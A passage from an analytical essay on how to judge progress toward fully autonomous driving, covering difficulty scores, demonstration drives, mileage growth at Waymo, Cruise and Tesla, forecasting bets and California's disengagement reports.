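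The researchers suggest that the score leaves out parts of the scene that matter. One of these may be which side of the road people drive on, though they don't mention it. People drive on the left in Singapore and on the right in Boston, but none of the nine patterns the score recognises, such as a car approaching a junction or a vehicle driving ahead, includes the side of the road.

Set against the three tests, the scores compare like this:

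| Score | Do raters or methods agree? | Does it predict failures on new systems and places? | Does it predict the work left? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perrone | His own figures depart from his formula | No check | Turns difficulty into test miles, by assumption |
| Ponn and colleagues | Roughly, among experts | Yes, for one simulated system on one kind of road | No attempt |
| Sadat and colleagues | A program gives repeatable ratings, but the weights vary with the task | Partly for forecasting, not for detection | No attempt |
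| Gyagenda and Roth | Yes, if people accept the same requirements | Invented vehicles only | Gives the shortfall, not the effort to close it |
| Braat and colleagues | A program gives repeatable scores, with equal weights by choice | Very weakly, for one planner in one new city | No attempt |

### Whether systems struggle in the same situations

Researchers could skip the features and weights, run several systems through the same situations, and call a situation hard if most of the systems do badly. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) has data of this kind. It tested five planners in simulation on 44 types of situation, with five routes for each type, and gave every planner perfect information about its surroundings. Its driving score runs from 0 to 100 and combines how much of the route the planner completed with penalties for its mistakes.

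The five planners broadly did well and badly in the same situations. All scored at least 87 when dealing with a stream of traffic on an interurban road, and none scored above 25 when turning with a pedestrian in the way. Such similar results would be very unlikely if the systems had nothing in common.

There were also sharp exceptions. PLUTO, the best planner overall, scored 100 at getting past a parked obstacle, while a planner based on a language model scored 24. But PLUTO scored only 13 at a construction site, while a planner that generates its path by a diffusion process scored 66. Each type of situation had only five routes, so some of these gaps will be due to chance.

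Comparing different kinds of system gives stronger evidence that the difficulty of a skill depends on the system. On the same benchmark, PLUTO succeeded in 44% of overtaking tests and 28% of emergency braking tests. TCP-traj, which drives from sensor data using a front camera, succeeded in 14% of overtaking tests and 60% of emergency braking tests. A single ranking of the two skills by difficulty would therefore be wrong for one of the systems.

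### Human crash rates as a scale

Police and insurance records may already provide a difficulty scale. If people crash twice as often per mile on one road as on another, one could call the first road twice as hard. A crash rate has a clear unit and needs no weights. Two analysts with the same records and definitions should get the same figure, so a crash rate does better on the first test than any expert score.

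However, crashes are too rare for analysts to rate small places quickly. At Kelly's estimate of one injury per million miles, a one-mile street with 500 vehicles a day would have one injury crash about every five and a half years. Analysts can combine similar streets, but deciding which streets are similar brings back the problem of choosing features. Adjusting a human benchmark for location, so that a company's cars are compared fairly with human drivers on the roads they use, is a narrower task that doesn't require the crash rate to measure difficulty.

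A human crash rate also depends on how people drive, as well as on how hard the road is. People drive drunk, tired or too fast, so a straight, empty country road can have a bad record at two in the morning. They also slow down in snow or stay at home, which hides some of the difficulty. A computer doesn't get drunk, and if snow were blocking its sensors, nobody knows whether slowing down would help it as much as it helps a person.

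Some situations that people handle easily are hard for machines. The human drivers in the motorway footage had no crashes, so judged by their record, all three groups of situations were equally easy. For the simple system of Ponn and colleagues, the groups differed greatly in difficulty. Newman's examples of fire crews and traffic cones on bonnets also support this, because people deal with them by understanding what other people are doing, and they rarely appear in human crash statistics. If Christiano is right about evolution, the human record is also a poor guide to how hard perception is for a machine.

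Roads may differ in the same way. Motorways have the lowest death rate per mile of any kind of road in most rich countries, so a scale built on human deaths would have suggested starting with them. Waymo nevertheless opened its Dallas service to the public without them. This doesn't prove that motorways are harder for its cars. Waymo may have left them out because a mistake at 65 miles an hour has worse consequences and stopping in a live lane is dangerous.

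### Why difficulty may depend on the system

In *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains*, Doctor, Task and colleagues (2023) try to deal with the difference between road and driver by dividing complexity in two. Their proposal is meant to cover domains from games to underwater robots. Intrinsic complexity exists whether or not any AI is present, and includes the objects in an environment, their relations, and the possible ways through a task. Extrinsic complexity depends on the AI system, including its goals, plans, sensors and skills. In their example, a large rock matters to a robot vacuum cleaner but not to a bulldozer. They do not specify the weights, and they did not test the idea on driving.

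Some of Doctor and colleagues' examples are evidence against using complexity to measure difficulty. The real world around a car is far more complex than a chessboard, but moving the car forward one yard is easier than beating a good chess player. Adding a boulder to a maze makes it more complex, but also easier to solve if the boulder blocks a wrong turning. They ask whether a more complex domain is always harder, and whether researchers could study difficulty separately from complexity.

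They also describe an underwater robot that other researchers developed in a simulator. In the real ocean, noise made its sensor readings vary even when nothing important had changed, so the robot kept abandoning its plans and making new ones. Its developers solved this by having it treat a range of readings as the same state. The sea was much more complex than the simulator, yet the robot needed one well-chosen fix. A score could rank the two environments correctly and still fail the third test, because it wouldn't show how little work it took to adapt the robot from one to the other.

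The AI researcher François Chollet takes this further in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that an observer can learn little from a system's skill at a task without knowing what was built into the system and how much practice it had, because enough prior knowledge or training data can produce a high level of skill at almost any fixed task. He therefore defines a task's "generalisation difficulty" relative to a system's training. Roughly, it is the share of the solution that the system could not have got from the best solution to its training tasks. It runs from 0, when what worked in training still works, to 1, when training was no help.

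Difficulty depends on a car's training as well as on the streets, so a score that describes only the streets cannot be right for every car. Suppose a car trained only in Phoenix and a car that has spent three winters in Minnesota both drive in Minneapolis in January. If the first car's training supplies 60% of what it needs there, the difficulty for it is 0.4. If the second car's training supplies 95%, the difficulty for it is 0.05. A summer dust storm in Phoenix might reverse the two figures. Chollet's measure can't replace street-only scores in practice, because it depends on the length of the shortest program that solves a task, which no general method can calculate.

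Some scores can still be useful despite his argument. Naismith's rule also leaves out the walker's experience, and it works tolerably because most walkers have similar legs and lungs. If the leading driving systems have similar sensors and training, one ranking of roads may suit most of them fairly well, and the broad agreement among the five planners is some evidence for that. But the ranking would need revising as training changed, because a hard road gets easier for a system that has trained on it.

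A more modest project would run one fixed reference system over the same thousand routes, in many cities and seasons, and publish how often it failed on each. That would give each route a repeatable score, and other companies could check whether their own failures followed the same pattern. A company whose cars had trained on very different roads would have good reason to dispute the ranking.

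## Judging a demonstration drive

Nobody appears to have run a reference test of that kind. Most people instead see a car complete a single trip, along with a video and a mileage figure. Engineers and enthusiasts have staged such drives for forty years.

### Drives from 1986 to 2026

Karpathy told Patel that the first demonstrations date from the 1980s, and gave the example of a Carnegie Mellon University truck that drove itself on roads in 1986. According to Roos, the university's researchers road-tested ALVINN, a neural network that followed the lane, in a converted army ambulance in 1989.

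Their best-known drive came in July 1995, when Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem took a Pontiac minivan from Pittsburgh to San Diego. According to Jochem's account in Crowe's *Back to the Future* (2015), they had built the vehicle and its software in about four months for under $20,000, using one camera and one computer. The program found the lane from its markings, kerbs, oil spots and ruts in snow, and it steered for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98.2%. New tarmac without lane markings, low sun and shadows made the researchers take the wheel, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015). *Navlab 5*, from Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, reports that they also worked the throttle and brake throughout, which would make it a Level 1 system today.

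Waymo's *In the driver's seat* (2020) reports that in 2009 Google's founders gave the engineers of the new self-driving project ten difficult 100-mile routes in California and asked them to complete each one without a human taking over. The team finished the first route that December and the rest by the middle of 2010. Karpathy, who had a friend at the project, got a ride around Palo Alto in about 2014. He remembers it as a perfect drive and thought at the time that the technology was very close.

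In 2016 Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. Tesla never made that drive, but its customers have since made similar ones. At the end of 2025 David Moss, who sells lidar scanners, went from Los Angeles to Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, in two days and 20 hours. He reported no interventions, even for parking, and no close calls (Teslarati). Three weeks later Alex Roy and two companions went from Los Angeles to New York through snow squalls (Hurd, 2026, *A Tesla Actually Drove Itself from Los Angeles to New York*). The only interruption came when Roy accidentally touched the wheel.

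| Drive | Miles | Share driven by the system |
|---|---|---|
| Pomerleau and Jochem, 1995 | 2,849 | 98.2%, steering only |
| Delphi, a car-parts maker, 2015 | 3,400 | 99% |
| Roy in a Tesla, 2015 | 2,995 | About 96% |
| Moss in a Tesla, 2025 | 2,732 | 100% |
| Roy in a Tesla, 2026 | 3,081 | 100%, apart from the accidental touch |

Jalopnik's *We Set A Cross-Country Record In A Tesla That Drove Itself* gives the figure for Roy's first trip. Ranked by the share of miles driven autonomously, a minivan that could not work its own brakes beats a Tesla built twenty years later. But most miles on an interstate are alike. Asked about the missing 1.8% of the 1995 trip, the roboticist John Leonard told Scientific American, in *Hands-Off Training*, that the challenge was still "dealing with those unexpected moments". Such a moment can last only a few seconds, so it hardly affects a percentage of the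 distance.

### What a clean drive can show

A clean drive, meaning one without a single intervention, is good evidence against a high failure rate and weak evidence about a low one. The mathematics is short. Suppose interventions happen at a constant average rate of r per mile, and that one doesn't make another more likely. The chance of getting through one mile without an intervention is then about 1 − r. For n miles it is (1 − r)ⁿ, which for small r is almost exactly

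P(no event) = e^(−rn)

The 95% upper limit on r is the rate at which a clean run of n miles would be a one-in-twenty stroke of luck. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 makes rn equal to the natural logarithm of 20, which is very nearly 3. So

upper limit on r = 3/n

After 3,000 miles without an intervention, the upper limit on the intervention rate is one per 1,000 miles. Karpathy didn't say how long his perfect ride was, but if it was 20 miles, the limit is about one per seven miles. Moss has since reported more than 20,000 miles without an intervention, according to SlashGear's *This Tesla Drove Itself For 20K Miles With Zero Human Intervention Involved*, which lowers the limit to one per 6,700 miles. At that rate, a typical American, who drives about 12,000 miles a year, could still need to intervene nearly twice a year.

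By the same formula, a system that needs help every 300 miles on average has about one chance in 22,000 of completing a 3,000-mile coast-to-coast trip without it. The chance is 37% for a system that needs help every 3,000 miles and 97% for one that needs it every 100,000 miles. A clean trip therefore all but rules out the first system but barely helps distinguish the other two, although one is more than thirty times as reliable as the other. Tesla's *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026) cites Moss's trip as proof of the system's "reliability, capability and ease". The trip is strong evidence of capability, but on reliability it shows only that the system needs help no more than about once every 900 miles.

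Assuming a constant rate is also generous. The AGI Friday newsletter post *Tesla's First Coast-to-Coast Drive with Zero Human Intervention* points out that freeway miles are relatively easy, and that perhaps nothing strange, such as a child running into the road, happened on the way. If 100 of 3,000 clean miles were on city streets, the upper limit on the intervention rate there would be one every 33 miles.

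### Why an intervention is not a crash

RAND, an American research organisation, estimates that human drivers have 190 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles, or about one per 526,000 miles. To show with 95% confidence that a system crashes no more often, its makers would need to drive it about 1.6 million miles without a crash, or more than 500 coast-to-coast trips in a row.

One intervention per 1,000 miles doesn't show that the Tesla is hundreds of times worse than a person, who crashes once per 526,000 miles. One per 1,000 is the worst rate that fits the evidence reasonably well, so the true rate could be far lower. Also, most interventions don't prevent a crash. When Cruise gave journalists their first rides in San Francisco in November 2017, the person at the wheel of one car took over after it had waited for more than a minute behind a taco truck. CleanTechnica's *Taco Truck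 Stumps GM/Cruise Self-Driving Car During San Francisco Media Demonstrations* (2017) explains that there was no danger and the driver just wanted to get moving.

Crashes also happen when the driver doesn't intervene in time. In September 2025 two Tesla enthusiasts set out from San Diego for Jacksonville, Florida, and hit a piece of debris before they had gone 60 miles. According to Electrek's *Tesla influencers tried Elon Musk's coast-to-coast self-driving, crashed before 60 miles* (2025), the passenger saw the debris well in advance, but the driver didn't put his hands on the wheel until the last second. Estimating crashes from interventions requires working out what the car would have done if left alone.

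AGI Friday's estimate of Tesla's progress has the same problem. The newsletter converts the 1995 minivan's 98.2% into 1.7 nines and gives Waymo 6 to 6.3, based on one to two million miles between crashes that were its fault. It guesses 5 for Tesla's driverless taxis in Austin, which puts Tesla about 75% of the way from the minivan to Waymo. But the minivan's figure is based on miles that a human steered and the other two on crashes, so the author is right to call the calculation naive.

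### Questions to ask about a drive

Even a long clean run is only as informative as the way people selected it. Four questions help to find out.

1. Who chose the route and the day? Hurd notes that Myrtle Beach wasn't the destination Musk had promised, and that going there avoided the north-east in winter. Moss also kept away from border checkpoints, where he would have had to take over however well the car drove, and he added miles rather than risk ending his run, according to a profile by DIY Wrap Club. Near the end of the trip he visited a test track without a charger, and his hosts brought one to his car because they "didn't want to risk any non-FSD mileage". AGI Friday first made this sound as if someone had followed him across the country, then corrected the post after a reader objected. He had mostly used ordinary charging stations. None of this is cheating, but it does mean that the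 run covers the trips he was willing to make. Roy followed a traditional route and set off despite a snowstorm in the Midwest, which makes his drive the better test.

2. How many attempts did the public not see? Roy's team had tried with each successive version of the software, and this was its first clean run. If a system needs an intervention every 1,000 miles, one attempt at 3,000 clean miles has a 5% chance of success, but twenty attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Tesla's software now counts each owner's miles since the last intervention, so a great many people are in effect making attempts, and the longest run gets the headlines. Google's ten clean routes added up to 1,000 miles, out of the 140,000 that its cars had driven in all by late 2010, according to eWeek's *Google Experimental Self-driving Cars Logged 140K Miles*. Failed demonstrations may stay private, too.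 Honda's chief executive took a ride in a Cruise car one April, and about 20 minutes in, the software switched itself off while the car was moving. The public learned of it from a news report, Efrati's *Technical Glitches Plague Cruise, GM's $19 Billion Self-Driving Car Unit*.

3. What did people prepare beforehand? Before the press rides of 2017, Cruise staff trimmed at least one bush so that the cars wouldn't mistake it for a moving object and swerve, a person briefed on the matter told The Information. Its 2018 investigation also found that Cruise had "blacklisted" some streets and junctions, including ones with faint traffic lights or a roundabout, and sent its cars around them. Employees' trips could take 10 or 20 minutes longer as a result. A passenger would have noticed a slow trip, but not the bush.

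4. Could an outsider choose the trip? Karpathy is "very unimpressed by demos", and least of all by those that someone has prepared just to show him. He thinks a little better of a demonstration he can interact with. A journalist who names a destination after getting into the car takes away most of the company's chance to select or prepare. A public taxi service goes further, because thousands of strangers choose the trips, though only within its operating domain.

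A clean run can also include driving that would probably have made an ordinary driver take the wheel. Roy's car left one of the team behind at a rest stop in Pennsylvania, and the others let it make a 90-minute detour to fetch him rather than take over. Moss put up with massive potholes and getting turned around in car parks, according to SlashGear.

### What a demonstration proves

One success is enough to show that something can be done, which matters most when people doubt it. In 1995 the American government was also paying for research into "smart highways", with magnets and sensors in the road to guide cars. Pomerleau and Jochem showed that a computer could steer for thousands of miles on existing roads, and Pomerleau argued that adding abilities to cars gradually was more practical than rebuilding every road. Google's engineers also had to start by proving that a car could drive itself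 at all, according to X, the Alphabet laboratory that housed the project. Later Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode in one of Google's cars from a park to a doctor's office. His trip was far shorter than the coast-to-coast drives, but it showed that a car could complete a trip without a driver aboard to step in, which those drives could not show because they had one.

One failure is enough to show that a system has a limit, but not how often it will fail. The crash on the way to Jacksonville showed that version 13.9 of Tesla's software could hit a large object in plain view. But a system that hit debris on average only once every 1,170 miles would still have a 5% chance of doing so within the first 60. The next version may also remove the limit or introduce a new one. Moss made his coast-to-coast drive on version 14.2. According to Lambert (2026), *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains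 a bit too much*, a driver using the newer version 14.3.7 in August 2026 said that the car had failed to stop at an active railway crossing and nearly driven into a train.

### From demonstration to product

Sterling Anderson, then in charge of Tesla's Autopilot, told Vanian (2016) that it is "easy to do a demo on a ten mile stretch of road" and enormously harder to cover every case in the world. The record supports him. In 1995 the Carnegie Mellon researchers expected fully autonomous driving in 10 to 20 years. Twenty years later, Pomerleau thought autonomous cars that people could buy or hire were still five or ten years away. In 2025 Tesla sent a new car to its buyer with nobody inside, but according to AGI Friday it had not done so again by April 2026.

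Karpathy attributes the gap between a working demonstration and a finished system to the serious consequences of failure, and counts the demonstration as only the first of his nines. Sacha Arnoud, a director of engineering at Waymo, said that "when you're 90% done you still have 90% to go". The Information explains this as the last tenth of the job needing ten times the effort of everything before it. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, has put a working demonstration at 1% of the work at best, according to Summify's *Waymo Co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov*, an automatic summary of an interview with him. The two estimates differ by about a factor of ten. On Arnoud's figure, a team with a working demonstration has about ten times as much work ahead of it as behind it, and on Dolgov's, at least 99 times as much.

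## Judging growth in miles, cars and cities

Growth figures are easier to follow than demonstrations. Companies and regulators publish them every few months, so anyone can plot them and extrapolate the trend. The clearest test of that method comes from Cruise, which ran driverless taxis in San Francisco and a few other cities in 2023.

### The Cruise extrapolation

In August 2023 Matthew Barnett, who studies trends in AI, found that the total miles driven by Cruise's driverless cars were growing about tenfold a year. Extending that trend gave nearly a trillion miles by the end of 2027. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, so driverless cars would soon have been almost everywhere. Barnett called the projection "wildly speculative" and thought Cruise's growth would probably slow before it reached a trillion miles. One reader, who had been unimpressed by the industry's growth until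 he saw the data, now expected robotaxis to reach a million rides a day in 2025, the level at which he would consider them a normal business.

Cruise had driven 5 million driverless miles by late October 2023, according to GM Authority's *Cruise Traveled 2 Million Driverless Miles In California In 2023*. Early that month, one of its cars trapped a pedestrian whom a human driver had just hit. California suspended the company later that month, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

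Even without the accident, the projection was fragile because any change in the assumed growth rate compounds over four years. Exactly tenfold annual growth from 5 million miles gives about 75 billion by the end of 2027. Reaching a trillion, about 13 times as many, requires growth of more than eighteenfold a year, so Barnett's curve must have been steeper than "about tenfold" suggests.

The curve showed how many miles the cars drove but not what those miles cost. After the suspension, The New York Times reported that Cruise had 400 cars, each costing $150,000 to $200,000. Growing that fleet tenfold four times would give four million cars, which would cost $600 billion even at the lower price. General Motors was spending about $2.4 billion a year on Cruise. A company with 40 cars can afford to grow its fleet tenfold in a year, but very few companies could afford to keep doing so.

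Mileage data also couldn't show that remote staff were helping the cars every few miles. The reader who had been won over changed his mind again when he learned this. The data also couldn't show that a regulator could end the service with one decision. Cruise's relations with the government mattered too. A law firm that investigated the accident blamed poor leadership, errors of judgement and an "us versus them" mentality.

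### Waymo's miles, rides and cities

Waymo has a longer record. It passed one million driverless miles in early 2023 (Waymo, 2023). EVMagz reports 96 million by June 2025, and Waymo's safety page lists 271.3 million by June 2026, so the total nearly tripled in a year.

A running total can only go up, which hides any slowdown. The miles driven in each quarter are more useful, and they can be worked out from Waymo's updates. The total was 127 million in September 2025 (CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025)), 170 million in Waymo's next update, and more than 220 million at the end of March, according to Waymo (2026). Waymo's cars drove about 31, 43, 50 and 51 million miles in successive quarters. Growth in quarterly miles had almost stopped by the spring, when Waymo also took its cars off the freeways.

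The March update was the first to analyse Atlanta, so some of that quarter's increase may be miles driven in earlier quarters. The 271.3 million miles cover only five metropolitan areas and leave out newer ones such as Miami, Nashville and Dallas, so Waymo's real total is higher. Growth in the spring may also have been faster than these figures show, because new cars were going to areas outside the count.

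The split by area shows something that the total hides:

| Area | Millions of miles to June 2025 | To June 2026 | Added in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.4 | 92.1 | 45.7 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 29.9 | 82.4 | 52.5 |
| Los Angeles | 16.5 | 67.1 | 50.6 |
| Austin | 3.2 | 21.1 | 17.8 |
| Atlanta | not counted | 8.6 | up to 8.6 |

Phoenix, with its wide streets and dry weather, accounted for 48% of the miles up to June 2025 but only about 26% of those added since. That shift matters more than total mileage for judging progress towards full autonomous driving.

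Extrapolations of rides have also gone wrong. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reported that Waymo went from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and projected a million a week by early 2026. If the growth between those two dates had continued, Waymo would have been giving about three million rides a week by October 2026. Stumpf puts the figure that month at more than half a million, or a little over 70,000 a day. Barnett's reader expected a million rides a day in 2025, about 14 times that daily figure.

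Cities are the least precise unit. At the start of September, Compton counted 14 with a Waymo service and Der letzte Führerscheinneuling counted 13 metropolitan areas, while Stumpf gives 15 for the same month. A city also counts as one whatever the size of its service area. Waymo's area in Las Vegas covers 24 square miles, according to Waymo (2026), against more than 340 in Phoenix. In October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles, about ten times its Las Vegas area, but the number of cities stayed the same.

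### How money alone can raise the miles

A fleet's mileage is the product of four numbers:

miles = cars × days × hours on the road per day × average speed

Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California between July and September 2026, according to Hubbard. Der letzte Führerscheinneuling puts Waymo's fleet at more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, or about 2,100 in all. Each car therefore drove about 170 miles a day over the 92 days. If each car was on the road for 12 hours a day, its average speed, including stops, was about 14 miles an hour.

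None of the four numbers measures how well the cars drive. Driving an extra hour a day on a freeway at 60 miles an hour would raise each car's mileage by about a third, though the company would have to be willing to use freeways.

Waymo has just borrowed $5 billion to expand. If its cars cost as much as Cruise's most expensive cars, the 16,000 it hopes to add by the end of 2027 would cost $3.2 billion. The loan could therefore pay for a fivefold rise in miles, if regulators allowed it.

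A fleet can drive more miles while giving fewer rides. In California, Waymo's miles rose 18% from the second quarter to the third, while its rides fell 3%, to 4.08 million. Miles driven with no ride assigned rose by half. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, though the extra miles may also have come from preparing for new areas or recovering from the freeway pause.

### A tiny share or steady doubling

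People can get opposite impressions from the same growth. Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles in 2024. Stewart's *Autonomous vehicle timeline* estimates that Waymo drove 27 million of them and assumes that it accounted for a quarter of all driving at Level 4 or above, so about one mile in 30,000 was autonomous. That share looks negligible, but if autonomous miles tripled every year, as Stewart says Waymo's did from 2014 to 2019, driverless cars would be close to universal around 2034. At 75% a year, Waymo's average from 2014 to 2024, the date would be about 2044.

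Both dates have problems. Stewart's figures are 100,000 miles for 2014 and about 8 million for 2019, an 80-fold rise, so the total multiplied by about 2.4 a year, not three. That correction alone moves the earlier date to about 2036. Waymo also did not reach its first million driverless miles until 2023, so nearly all of the 8 million must have been supervised, and his curve starts with supervised miles and ends with driverless ones.

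Newer figures give a similar result. Waymo drove about 175 million miles in the year to June 2026, or about one in every 18,000 miles driven in the United States. It would need to double that figure a little over 14 times to match all American driving, which would take until about 2040 at one doubling a year, or about 2047 at one every 18 months.

Counting doublings can mislead because the difficulty may not be spread evenly across them. Suppose half of all American miles are on roads much like those Waymo already serves, and the other half involve heavy snow, remote country roads and everything else it avoids. Waymo could then double its miles 13 times without learning to drive in any of the conditions it now avoids. Measured in doublings, it would be more than nine-tenths of the way to driving every American mile, but the hardest part could all lie in the final doubling.

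### Miles of different kinds

Adding up miles treats them as interchangeable, and the companies disagree about whether they are. In August 2026 Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, wrote in Waymo's list of lessons from its first 200 million miles that simply improving a driver-assistance system to reach full autonomy is a "false summit", a point that looks like the top of a mountain but isn't. Thirumalai thinks Level 4 takes a system that engineers have built for the purpose, tested on closed courses and then run with nobody in the car. Lambert (2026) points out in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* that Tesla is trying to do what Waymo advises against.

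A gap between the two is likely because a Level 2 system can rely on the driver to take over when it fails. A company could therefore improve the system's steering and braking for years without making it able to handle its own failures.

The main argument for Tesla's approach is that it accumulates supervised miles quickly. Tesla's customers drive roughly 29 million miles a day with the system engaged, according to Carscoops, so they match Waymo's total driverless mileage in less than ten days. If the hard part of driving is understanding rare situations, a fleet that size will encounter many more of them. Axios notes that rapid advances in AI could give newer companies a faster route than Waymo's.

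The nearest thing to a public reply from Tesla came in October, when Musk responded to a chart of driverless miles in Austin by declaring that the race with Waymo "was never a real contest". Tesla had reported 438,000 miles there in one week, against 406,000 for Waymo. But Lambert (2026) explains in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that the chart compared Tesla's best week with Waymo's weekly average for April to June. Nationally, Waymo averaged 3.90 million miles a week in that period, seven times the 558,000 of Tesla's best week.

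Musk's comparison was unfair, but Tesla's miles are still evidence of progress. Tesla drives half a million miles a week with no safety monitor aboard, which puts it some way beyond driver assistance, at least in one city. Only Tesla could show how much its customers' supervised miles contributed to this.

Miles differ in the type of road as well as in the level of supervision. Of the first 10 billion miles that Tesla's customers drove with the system, 3.7 billion were in cities. City miles also vary. Waymo estimates on its safety page that, on the kinds of road its taxis use, human drivers are in 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Human crash rates are an imperfect guide to what is hard for machines, but this difference is reason enough not to count a mile in one city as equal to a mile in the other.

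Simulated miles are the hardest to compare with anything else. Waymo drives tens of billions of them, compared with millions of real miles a week. It relies on simulations in which other traffic reacts to its car, and engineers can use them to try a thousand versions of a driver cutting across three lanes. A well-chosen simulated mile may therefore be worth far more than a real one on an empty road. But a simulated mile on an empty road is worth almost nothing, and the total counts both equally. Waymo warns that simulations may not capture situations that nobody has thought of.

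### Thresholds stated in miles

Musk has several times said how many miles of driving it would take to solve, or nearly solve, self-driving. In *Master Plan, Part Deux*, Musk (2016) expected that regulators around the world would want "something on the order of 6 billion miles (10 billion km)" before they approved it. Tesla's cars were then covering just over 3 million miles a day, a rate at which 6 billion miles would have taken about five and a half years. He did not explain the figure, which may be a conversion from the rounder 10 billion km.

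Six billion miles could be a reasonable amount of evidence about safety. Musk cited one death for every 89 million miles of American driving. By the rule from the last section, a system would need to drive three times as far, 267 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Over 6 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 67 deaths, so a much safer system would stand out clearly. But this comparison works only if the system drives all the miles itself and the software stays much the same throughout. Supervised miles over many versions of the software meet neither condition.

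In 2022 Musk still thought 6 billion miles was "probably the right order of magnitude", according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk still estimates 6 billion Tesla FSD miles*. By then, testers had driven about 35 million miles with Tesla's system. The total was nearly 6 billion by the end of September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026), and in January 2026 Musk wrote that safe unsupervised driving needed "roughly 10 billion miles of training data". He was discussing how far NVIDIA lagged behind Tesla, so he had a reason to prefer a large figure.

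Electrek calls this a moved goalpost, which is fair because the number rose just as Tesla was reaching the old one. The target's meaning also changed between 2016 and 2026, from the miles regulators would ask for to the miles the software needed to learn from.

Tesla passed 10 billion miles in May 2026, but its customers still had to watch the road. According to The Next Web, Musk said in April that unsupervised driving would reach their cars in the fourth quarter at the earliest. He also admitted that the computer in about four million Teslas could not support it, however much data the company collected.

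None of this strictly refutes him, because he had written that 10 billion miles were needed, not that they would be enough. But read that way, the threshold doesn't predict when full autonomy will arrive, and nothing that happens when Tesla passes it could count as evidence against it. A threshold can be a test only if its author says beforehand what the system will be able to do once it gets there.

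### Bets on a finish line

Some forecasters have instead tried to define success in terms that both sides of a bet could check. Christiano's lost bets were mostly about whether self-driving taxis would be available in ten American cities by July 2023. He first bet on this in early 2016, at even odds, and that April he put the probability at 60%. When the date came, he counted Phoenix as the first city that might qualify.

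Even then people disagreed about how many cities had an "available" service, a term that had seemed clear in 2016, when no services existed. One reader listed eight cities where Cruise was operating or had announced plans. Others replied that San Francisco might not count, because both companies there had a waiting list and Cruise served many of its users only between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., in half of the city.

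Some of Christiano's bets were stricter and required the service to cover more than half of a city's commutes. He calculated coverage by multiplying the share of days when the weather let the cars run by the share of commutes that started and ended within the service area. A service that could run on 90% of days and reach half of the commutes would cover 45% and fail. This is a better measure than a count of cities, because a company can't pass by serving only a few square miles around a city's hotels.

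After losing, Christiano made a new forecast. His median date for when the public could hail a driverless car in ten of the 50 largest American cities was early 2026, two and a half years away. Waymo reached ten by September 2026, so his median was off by at most about eight months. The exact date again depends on definitions, because Waymo began opening gradually in San Diego in September but did not let everyone there download the app and ride until October.

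The prediction market *Will at least 10 world cities have a generally available self-driving taxi* had a similar problem. It counted only services offered on terms like those of Uber and Lyft, and excluded any that the company or local authorities treated as a restricted experiment. One trader liked the market but sold his shares because there were "too many uncertainties around resolution".

The programmers John Carmack and Jeff Atwood made their bet in 2022, with $10,000 going to a charity of the winner's choice. According to Atwood's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, Carmack wins if Level 5 cars are commercially available to passengers in at least one of the ten most populous American cities by 1 January 2030. The car must do all the driving in all conditions, except natural disasters and emergencies, and the passenger only chooses a destination. Atwood bet against it because he thinks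 everyone underestimates how hard full autonomous driving is.

The two parts of the definition conflict. Waymo already sells rides in six of the ten largest cities, including Los Angeles, Houston and Phoenix, so the condition about cities is easy to meet. The condition about Level 5 is very hard to meet, because a taxi that has to stay within Houston is Level 4 however well it drives there. If Carmack can win only with a car that drives anywhere, the reference to major cities adds almost nothing. If a car that handles every street and storm in one city is enough, the bet is about something well short of Level 5. The two men would also need to decide who judges the level, since manufacturers normally assign it themselves. Atwood and Carmack could settle this now by agreeing on a list of trips that the car would have to complete.

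### When growth is evidence

Growth in driverless miles can be informative because a company that takes the driver out of its cars accepts responsibility for their mistakes. It makes that decision using failure records that outsiders never see, so if it then multiplies its fleet, it probably expects the consequences of those mistakes to stay bearable. Growth in Tesla's supervised miles is much less informative in this way, because its customers remain legally responsible for their cars.

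Cruise shows that the inference can fail. General Motors had accepted the liability and California had allowed the service, and within three months of Barnett's forecast both had reason to regret it. Waymo has lasted much longer. Cruise had one accident that ended its service in about 5 million miles, and at that rate Waymo would have had more than 50 such accidents by June 2026. Instead, California's regulator approved a larger territory for Waymo in August, covering 18 counties. This is probably both because such accidents are much rarer with Waymo's cars and because Waymo deals with regulators better than Cruise did, and only the first reason concerns driving.

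Growth also makes a constant failure rate harder to tolerate. Suppose a company's cars make one serious mistake every million miles. At 50,000 miles a week they make two or three a year, which the public may hardly notice, but at 4 million miles a week they make four a week. A company that keeps growing for years without losing its permits or its passengers has therefore probably been reducing its failure rate, even if it publishes no data on its failures.

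Growth is most informative when it takes a company into conditions it used to avoid. People would learn little about full autonomous driving from more cars in Phoenix. Waymo's Denver service is about to have its first winter with public passengers, and the number of hours it stays open during snowstorms will be a better sign of progress than the miles it adds that winter.

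## Judging counts of human interventions

Counts of human interventions give people outside a company some information about how often its cars get into trouble, which total miles driven do not. While a car still has a human at the wheel, someone can record each disengagement (each time that person takes over or the system hands back control) and divide the miles driven by the number of disengagements. The result looks like a failure rate. California collected such figures from companies for more than a decade, and volunteers now collect them from Tesla owners.

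### What California asked for

Companies that tested automated cars on California's public roads had to send an annual report to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* required them to include every time the automated mode switched off because the technology had failed, or a test driver took immediate control because safety required it. For each one, the company had to give the type of road, who or what ended the automated driving, and the cause, in words a layperson could follow. It also had to give the miles each car drove each month.

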